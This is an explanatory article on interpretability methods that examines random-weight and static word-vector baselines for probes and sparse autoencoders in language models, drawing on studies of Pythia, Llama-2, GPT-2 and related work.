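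Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use regressions to predict brain recordings from a language model's activations on the same text. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained models predicted the recordings surprisingly well, and suggested that the structure of the human cortex might likewise give children a head start in learning language. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested untrained models on brain scans of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. In the regions that responded most reliably, predictions from an untrained LSTM had an average correlation of about 0.063 with the recordings. A fixed random vector for each word, with no network, did equally well, and untrained transformers did worse. Pasquiou and colleagues attribute these scores to the brain responding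 similarly each time a word recurs, which any method that gives each word its own vector can exploit. Training improved the predictions, especially for transformers.

### Training only the embeddings

All these experiments leave the layers random and train a probe on the result. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) also kept the attention and feed-forward layers at their initial random weights, but they trained the token and position embeddings and the unembedding table, which turns the last layer's vectors into a score for each possible next token.

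A two-layer network of this kind, with 1,024 numbers per vector, reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding two ten-digit numbers, finding the value listed after a given marker, and checking whether parentheses balance. For the first task, the trained tables held about 204,000 values and the frozen layers about 25 million.

Training the embeddings was essential. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, which amounts to fitting a linear probe on a completely random network, accuracy on new modular additions was 0.4%, about the same as guessing. The layers were equally random whether or not the embeddings were trained, but they could use only the input from trained embeddings. A completely random control can therefore underestimate what random layers can do with better input.

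The resulting networks resembled fully trained ones in ways that interpretability researchers usually take as signs of learning. In modular addition, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as in ordinary trained networks. In the marker task, one attention head linked each value to the marker before it, and a head in the next layer used that link to find the answer. Researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head and have studied it extensively in trained language models. Attention depends on both the incoming vectors and the attention weights, so training the vectors was enough to produce an induction head. Finding one therefore doesn't show that training shaped the attention weights.

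Zhong and Andreas attribute the success to the geometry of wide networks. The embeddings confine the activations to a small number of dimensions in which the random layers already compute roughly the right function, and a wide network has many such subspaces. With 16 numbers per vector instead of 1,024, the random transformer's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size still reached 97.2%. The method also worked less well when the task needed many dimensions. When random transformers had to imitate other small networks, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network went from 12 to 32.

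Networks with random layers also did worse at memorization and ordinary text. Of 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained network with 128 numbers per vector recalled 80.5% and its counterpart with random layers recalled 4.5%. On simple children's stories, the best fully trained networks had a loss of 1.35 and a random transformer with 512 numbers per vector had a loss of 2.64. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 4 and 14 equally likely tokens, respectively. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences about the right characters, but its stories made little sense.

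In the arithmetic tasks, the random layers do the computation and the trained tables select it, so neither part has the capability by itself. This doesn't establish that ordinary models add numbers the same way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training might refine mechanisms already available at the start or replace them with others.

### Freezing only the embeddings

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, kept the embedding table fixed while training the layers. To build the table, a program drew each token in a standard font, resized the drawing to a small square such as 32 × 32 pixels, and flattened it into a list of numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the drawings vary most, then turned each list into an input vector. In a plot, the vectors clustered by token length, with no sign of grouping by meaning.

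The largest models had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Their training loss curves almost matched those of otherwise identical models with trainable embeddings. When Bochkov replaced the drawings with random black-and-white noise, the model still learned, though 5 to 10 times more slowly. A language model evidently does not need an embedding table that places related words near each other, because the layers above it can learn those relationships.

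Bochkov also claims that trainable embeddings interfere with reasoning, citing scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29%, while its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25%. Both models scored below that, so the difference is not evidence about reasoning. It might reflect how often each model answered in the expected format, for example.

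The drawings also carry some meaning, because words that look alike, such as "teach" and "teacher", often have related meanings. The noise version removes this help, which may be one reason it learned so slowly. Bochkov concludes by elimination that meaning must arise in the layers, having measured loss and exam scores but not probed the layers to find where the representations of related words become similar.

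An ordinary model can store what it learns in both its embeddings and its later layers. Bochkov's plot of the trained embeddings from Mistral Nemo, a 2024 language model, shows numbers, professions and animals loosely grouped. When researchers freeze one part of a network, everything it learns has to go into the other part, so these two experiments show where a capability can sit but not how an unrestricted model distributes it. Finding that out requires measurements on the unrestricted model.

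### Geometric constraints: pretrained models, random models and raw numbers

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) combine the untrained-network control with strong classifiers on the raw input. They gave eight pretrained language models engineering sketches written out as text. The text listed the type and numerical parameters of every line, circle and other element, but the constraints were removed. They used one linear probe to identify the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, from eight possibilities. They used another to classify the whole sketch as under-constrained, well constrained or over-constrained, which roughly means that its constraints leave some freedom of movement, are exactly enough to fix the shape, or are more than enough.

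The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose test examples they also used for the classifiers on the raw numbers. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1. Boosted trees are a standard nonlinear classifier that combines many small decision trees.

| Method | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole sketch |
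|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Linear probe on random Llama | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Boosted trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe on pretrained Llama | 0.717 | 0.728 |

Compared with the random model, pretraining adds 0.186 to the score for relations but only 0.047 to the score for the whole sketch, and the pattern is the same in all eight models. Random layers that process the numbers make most of the information about the whole sketch linearly readable, much as a random layer made exclusive-or readable. Someone who saw only the last row would probably conclude that Llama understands whole sketches slightly better than individual relations.

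Boosted trees trained on the raw numbers reach 0.697 without any language model, which also limits the claim about relations. This suggests that pretraining has mainly put information already in the input into a form that a linear probe can use. That form is still valuable when labels are scarce. With only 400 labelled pairs, boosted trees on the raw numbers scored at most 0.484, while linear probes on three pretrained models scored between 0.611 and 0.627. The probes' success also depends partly on the order in which the text lists the elements, since shuffling that order lowered the pretrained models' scores by between 0.107 and 0.129.

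The models made poor use of this information when they had to name the relation themselves, scoring between 0.028 and 0.344, while probes on the same examples scored around 0.7. Fine-tuning three of the models on the 400 labelled pairs raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699, but it could have changed the activations as well as how the models turn them into answers.

The design may slightly favour pretraining. Liang and colleagues chose the layer where each pretrained model did best on relations and tested its random counterpart at the same layer, which may not be the random model's best. They also used only one set of random weights per architecture, so their confidence intervals omit variation between random draws. This matters more for the whole-sketch result, where the gain from pretraining is only 0.04 to 0.05. But the random models' scores on that task stayed between 0.676 and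 0.690 across all eight architectures, which suggests that the gain is small but real.

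## Sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels, whereas a probe can only find a property that a researcher has already labelled. Even when thousands of an SAE's directions seem to have clear meanings, the network may not have learned those meanings. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. By the usual scores, features from the random models were often about as interpretable as features from the trained ones.

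The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title narrows the claim to the scores. Heap and colleagues don't argue that SAEs on trained models find nothing.

### Five versions of Pythia

The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five conditions.

| Condition | Layers | Token embeddings |
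|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| All weights re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Initialization | The random weights from which Pythia's training started | The same |
| Noise | Trained | Fresh random numbers every time a token occurs |

In the three conditions with random layers, a token gets the same vector every time it occurs, even if that vector is meaningless. Only the noise condition gives the same token a different vector each time. Unlike Zhong and Andreas, who trained embeddings to suit frozen random layers, Heap and colleagues trained nothing inside the randomized models.

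They then trained SAEs on each version's activations for 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active on each token.

### The fuzzing score

SAEs have too many features for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model explain and score them. Heap and colleagues mainly used a score called fuzzing.

1. Run the network over a body of text and collect the passages where the feature is most active.
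2. Show these to a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short explanation of what they have in common.
3. Take a set of passages and put special characters around some of the tokens. In some passages the marked tokens really did activate the feature, and in others they did not.
4. Give the language model the explanation and ask which passages have the correct tokens marked.
5. Compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.

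For Pythia-6.9b, with 100 features sampled from each SAE, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the noise condition stays near chance. The SAEs also reconstruct the activations of the random networks about as well as those of the trained one.

The sampled features suggest why. One feature from layer 20 of a fully re-randomized model fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another fires on "Christian", including in "Hans Christian Andersen", and its explanation mentions religion and technology. Heap and colleagues print nine sample features from the random models, and each fires on a single token in the passages that activate it most strongly, even at layer 28. Because the token's vector is the same each time, a random layer maps it to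 a recognizable activation, and the SAE can learn a feature for it. A judge can then do well if the explanation roughly indicates which word to look for.

In the noise condition, "Stark" enters the network as a different vector each time. The activations don't depend on the word, so no explanation based on the text can predict when a feature fires. This shows that fuzzing scores aren't automatically high, but a network can score higher than this control simply by keeping its tokens distinct.

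The random versions of Pythia-70m scored relatively poorly, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because features become more specific as the SAE grows. The SAE sizes are consistent with this explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs had 32,768 features for Pythia-70m and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9b, so only the larger SAE has room for a separate feature for every token.

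The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1b, much smaller SAEs with only four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar fuzzing scores. Part of the problem is that the score relies on a written explanation of each feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature.

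### Counting the tokens behind a feature

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate trained from random networks. Take the passages where a feature is most active, and let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature that fires only on the token "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers respond less to particular words. In the random models, it stayed low at every depth.

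Entropy is informative together with the fuzzing score. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because features in the noise condition had the highest entropy and meant nothing. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9b, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor fuzzing scores. Some features in the trained model also fired on many tokens but still scored well, which means a single description covered their varied tokens.

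Entropy can also understate how much a trained network computes, because low entropy doesn't prove that a feature merely copies the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found over a hundred features in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing has an entropy near zero, just like a feature for "Stark", but the network must use the surrounding text to compute it.

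### Why random weights preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues use a toy model to explain how a random network could have features at all. Suppose an input vector x is a mixture of a few directions from a long list:

x = Dz + ε.

The columns of D are the directions, z holds their coefficients, most of which are close to zero, and ε is a little noise. An SAE's job is to recover z from x. Now multiply x by a random weight matrix W:

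Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The result has the same form as before, with the columns of WD as the new directions and the same coefficients z. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find the same features, firing on the same inputs. If W is invertible, the multiplication loses no information.

Token embeddings are an extreme case. Let D be the embedding table and let z contain a single 1, in the position of the current token. Then x is that token's embedding, and Wx is another vector for the same token. The SAE can learn one feature per token either before or after multiplication by W.

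Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with ReLU units. The data mixed 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs could describe this data with far fewer active features than they needed for structureless Gaussian noise. After both had passed through a random network, the difference almost disappeared, because the SAEs could then describe the noise sparsely too. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. The GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

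Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. Preservation seems to account better for the fuzzing scores, because structure that a network creates out of noise has no connection to the text, and in the noise condition the SAEs found nothing that an explanation could predict.

### Tests on which trained networks win

When these results appeared, commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted them but pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to explain. They also noted that Anthropic had already trained SAEs on a random network in 2023. In that experiment, Bricken and colleagues randomized a one-layer transformer by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix.

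Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where automated scores distinguished the two networks, but only one of its two scores did. When a language model used explanations to predict where features would fire, the random network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's. Some of the random network's features fired on a single token and were very easy to predict. The rest were about as hard to interpret as individual neurons, and the trained network's features did better than those.

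The other automated score tested whether an explanation of a feature predicts its effect on the network's output. Given the explanation, the language model had to distinguish next tokens that the feature makes more likely from randomly chosen ones. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. Bricken and colleagues argue that this score is better evidence about the network, because the SAE has no access to the weights that turn its features into predictions. Even a single-token feature can pass this test if the network has learned what tends to follow the token.

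*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger difference in transformers trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. In these games, SAE features can be checked against known facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage is the F1 score of the SAE feature that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered by combining the features that are at least 95% precise for some fact. The table shows the best results.

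| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks have coverage above zero partly because a feature that fires often will sometimes match a common fact. They almost completely fail at reconstruction, which requires high precision.

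Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so sparse structure in the input already reflects meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. The scores also measure different things. A feature can score well on fuzzing if it follows any pattern that a language model can describe, including the presence of a token. The chess score measures how well features capture facts that usually depend on many earlier moves, so the identity of the current token helps little.

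Even this test needs a control for easy answers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that if pieces on their starting squares are counted, chess reconstruction scores 0.52 at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board. An SAE could get many of those pieces right simply by detecting that the game has just begun. The survey found no comparable control in the language-model benchmarks it examined.

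Language models with random weights also do badly on some tests that don't involve SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the raw dimensions of the activations. Its average detection scores, where 0.5 is chance, were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for random versions. With random weights, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. It tested only one set of random weights per model.

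### Subtracting the token

If token identity accounts for so many features, one remedy is to handle it separately. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a publicly available set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others. An SAE lowers its error most by reconstructing what occurs most often.

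Their alternative, the tokenized SAE, adds a lookup table with one vector per token. The reconstruction of an activation a at token t becomes

â = W_dec f(a) + b + W_lookup(t),

where f(a) holds the feature activations, W_dec holds their directions and b is a constant vector. Each entry in the table starts out as the activation the network produces when it reads that token alone, after a marker for the start of the text. Training then adjusts it. The ordinary features no longer need to reconstruct the token and can specialize in what the context adds.

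At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 features from each SAE, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantic content), without knowing which SAE each came from. For one SAE design, the lookup table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is small, and they call the ratings preliminary.

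The lookup table works like a baseline built into the SAE, but it removes more than the input encoder's contribution. Its entries are activations at layer 8, so they include anything the first layers have learned about a token in isolation, such as that "Paris" is a city. The table also covers only single tokens, so the ordinary features still have to represent pairs. Training tokenized SAEs on a random transformer would be a useful further test, since the table should capture most of what ordinary features would otherwise pick up there.

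One can also leave the SAE unchanged and calculate what the tokens a feature fires on would predict by themselves. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) does this for a transformer trained on people's disease histories, in which the tokens are events such as diagnoses. Suppose a feature seems associated with male patients. Let B_t be the share of men among patients with token t, and let π_t be the share of the feature's activity that falls on that token. The share of men expected from the tokens alone is Σ_t π_t B_t. If the feature fires mainly on prostate cancer, this number is close to 1, and the association with men is no evidence that the network has learned anything about sex. Only a departure from the expected share would suggest that context matters. According to the paper, some of its patient-level labels use the whole cohort as the reference instead, so those labels are not adjusted for tokens.

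### Randomizing the SAE instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has two main sets of weights. The SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They tested three restricted versions:

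- The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, while the SAE's encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine when features fire, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The paper reports that its baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a feature. Sparse probing measures how well the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies new examples. Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and tests whether the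 model then places Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

These headline figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives results for one common SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
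|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in probing but does much worse in editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing but not in probing. At layer 19, the best baseline scored 0.76 in probing, compared with 0.81 for the trained SAE. Across all models and designs tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. "Match" therefore overstates the result, although the gaps are small for SAEs with such severe restrictions.

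The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because the limit on its movement leaves it considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this freedom doesn't explain the whole result.

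The high interpretability scores are less surprising given that they depend on when a feature fires. The SAE's encoder controls this, and both decoder baselines train the encoder without restriction. With the frozen encoder, where random weights determine when features fire, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Heap and colleagues' random networks and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs expose different failures. An SAE trained on a random network may correctly describe structure in the activations, but training the network did not produce that structure. When a partly random SAE is applied to a trained network, the activations do reflect what the network learned, but a good score doesn't show that the SAE has found the directions the network uses. An SAE result can have either problem without the other, so a researcher who claims to have found a network's learned features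 needs both controls.

The problem with the SAE's directions is clearer in artificial data, where the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones, which fits Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that SAEs trained on text concentrate on frequent tokens. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

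### Reproducibility and sparse computation

Some newer measures don't depend on how easy a feature is to describe. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction or to predicting the next token, and more often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

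Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' results to argue that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible. Comparing features across seeds should reveal a frozen decoder, since each seed gives it different random directions. However, the comparison doesn't rule out token identity as the source of a feature's interpretability, because some of the stable features were for single words.

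Reproducibility scores need their own chance level, since large sets of random directions will contain some similar pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares SAEs with random sets of directions. In its experiments with limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random level.

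Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measure what a layer does with its features. They train one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, then calculate how much a small change in each input feature would change each output feature. With 32 features active on each side, there are 1,024 such effects for every token. An extra penalty during training pushes most of these effects toward zero, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

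The penalty was the same for trained and re-randomized Pythia models, but the trained ones had far fewer substantial effects of input features on output features. A single-token feature that passes unchanged through random layers can get a high fuzzing score, but the random block still connects it to many output features. Counting these effects is therefore a more direct test of learned computation than scoring the interpretability of individual features. So far the measure covers one feed-forward block at a time, and Farnik and colleagues describe the comparison with random weights as preliminary.

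## Maps, dates, pain and emotions read from word vectors alone

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so a trained model may outperform it by learning only that words such as "Paris" and "Lyon" occur in similar sentences. Static word vectors can help test this, because they record which words occur together but don't process particular sentences. In 2026, Barenholtz used them to re-examine four published claims, about places, dates, pain and emotions.

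### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Smaller datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They took the activation at the last token of each name and trained a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict coordinates or dates from it.

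Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death on names left out of their training. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.91 and 0.84. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes trained on some kinds of place also worked fairly well on others. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn grounded representations of the real world rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", though they claimed only the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

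They also identified a weakness in this evidence. Suppose Llama-2 has a separate direction for each country, which is active when a place is in that country. A probe could weight the direction for France by France's latitude, and do the same for every other country. Its predictions would then put each place near the middle of its country and form a convincing map, even though the model represented only which country each place is in. The geometry would have come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

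To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on a ranking measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes usually placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real layout, since directions for larger regions could produce the same result.

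### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz used the same names, the same division into training and test items and the same type of probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Such an average can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article and so gives separate vectors to places or people that share a name.

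The table shows R² on the test items, with latitude before longitude. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have an entity vector, so the last two columns repeat the comparison on those items only. For the two language models, Barenholtz chose the layer without using the test data.

| What the probe reads | Places | Year of death | Places with an entity vector | Year of death, figures with an entity vector |
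|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | – | – | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | – | – | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0 at the last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Pythia-2.8B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.52 | – | – |
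| Pythia-2.8B, chosen layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 at the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, chosen layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

Averaged static word vectors explain about half of the variance, and the language models clearly do better. Little of their advantage comes from having longer vectors, since reducing Llama-2's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the length of the static vectors, lowered R² by only about 0.02.

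Averaging the input embeddings over all of a name's tokens, instead of using only the last one, brings the models only to about the level of static vectors. Barenholtz concludes that assembling names from fragments doesn't explain the later gain. That may be too strong, because an average records which fragments a name contains but not which place they spell. Recognizing the place happens in the layers above, and the Wikipedia2Vec results suggest that it matters a great deal. Replacing the average of a name's words with the vector for the identified entity raises R² from 0.61 and 0.66 to 0.79 for places, and from 0.65 to 0.80 for years of death.

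Static vectors can contain geographic information because people write differently about different places. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe similarity to place names varied with the places' location. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to American universities such as "purdue" and "baylor". These words don't refer to coordinates, but the similarity of some of them to place names correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

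Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how this can produce a map or timeline. They assume that two words i and j occur near each other with probability

P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij),

where P_i and P_j are the words' overall frequencies, d_ij is their distance in space or time, and C depends on nothing but that distance. For evenly spaced items such as years, they prove that the main directions of variation in the word vectors are then waves over position, which also accounts for the circle formed by the months. A linear probe can combine a few of these waves to recover the year, and each additional wave improves the resolution. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in language-model activations.

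Their result makes Gurnee and Tegmark's two alternatives less distinct, because if the statistics of text depend on real distances, a compressed record of those statistics already contains a rough map.

### Countries and centuries

To find out what a high R² requires, Barenholtz compared the probes with an oracle that is given only each place's country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's 0.88. A similar oracle given only the century of each figure's death reaches 1.00 after rounding. A high R² on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a model has a detailed map or, as Gurnee and Tegmark worried, only a list of countries.

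Barenholtz then subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated the remainders. This measures how well a probe orders places within a continent or country.

| Correlation, latitude / longitude | Within continents | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
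| Country oracle | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0, by construction |

Llama-2 is much better than GloVe at ordering places within continents, but most of that advantage could come from information about which country each place is in. Its ordering within countries is weak, though clearly better than GloVe's. Within centuries, no correlation for years of death exceeded 0.12 on these items, but that test is demanding because Llama-2's typical error was 95 years, about as long as a century.

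The language models look better when judged by distance in kilometres than by R². For places with an entity vector, the median error is 758 km for Llama-2, 1,192 km for Pythia, 2,448 km for the entity vectors and 3,480 km for GloVe. Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is about half as large. R² penalizes large misses heavily, so Pythia presumably makes a few very bad predictions among many fairly good ones.

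Barenholtz also trained probes with one whole continent left out at a time. All of them did worse than predicting the average of the test coordinates. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. A probe can estimate a missing country's position from its neighbours, but a missing continent may lie outside the range of its training data. This failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a map, since longitude isn't a linear function of position on a globe.

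The language models did generalize slightly when Barenholtz left out one of five periods of history, but the static vectors didn't generalize at all. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero.

### What activations share with word vectors

Similar scores don't show that two representations contain the same information. Barenholtz therefore trained a linear map to predict each language model's activations from static vectors, subtracted the predicted part and ran the probes again. The predicted part accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but without it Llama-2's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for places, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for years of death. Removing random directions with the same share of variance, or repeating the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names,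 made almost no difference.

This shows that Llama-2 and GloVe contain some of the same information, but not how Llama-2 acquired it. Even if Llama-2 had a genuine map, a linear function of GloVe vectors could predict part of it, because GloVe also contains information about location. The subtraction would remove that part wherever it came from.

A second experiment removed everything a linear map could predict from the country or century alone. R² dropped to 0.01 or less on every target, so the probes had depended almost entirely on group membership. But a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original had. For Llama-2, the correlations rose from 0.35 to 0.55 and from 0.23 to 0.53. Errors between countries dominate a worldwide regression, so fitting the differences within countries does little to reduce the original probe's total error. The weak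 ordering in the table above therefore understates what the activations contain.

Most of this finer information also can't be linearly predicted from GloVe. After Barenholtz removed the part that could be, the correlations for Llama-2 were still 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz doesn't report how well a refitted probe would do on GloVe vectors with country membership removed, so the size of Llama-2's advantage is uncertain. The American dataset would be another useful test because all its places are in one country, but Barenholtz did not run static vectors on it. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.80 there, though knowing the state might account for much of that.

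### What a static baseline measures

Only the scores from layer 0 and the averaged input embeddings measure what Llama-2's own embedding table contains. For places, they happen to be close to GloVe's score, but GloVe's score should not be treated as an estimate of what Llama-2 receives as input. Training shapes the embedding table, so Llama-2 learned the geographic information in it, even though no attention layer computed that information. The tokenizer is the only frozen part, and nothing in these results suggests that it supplies this information.

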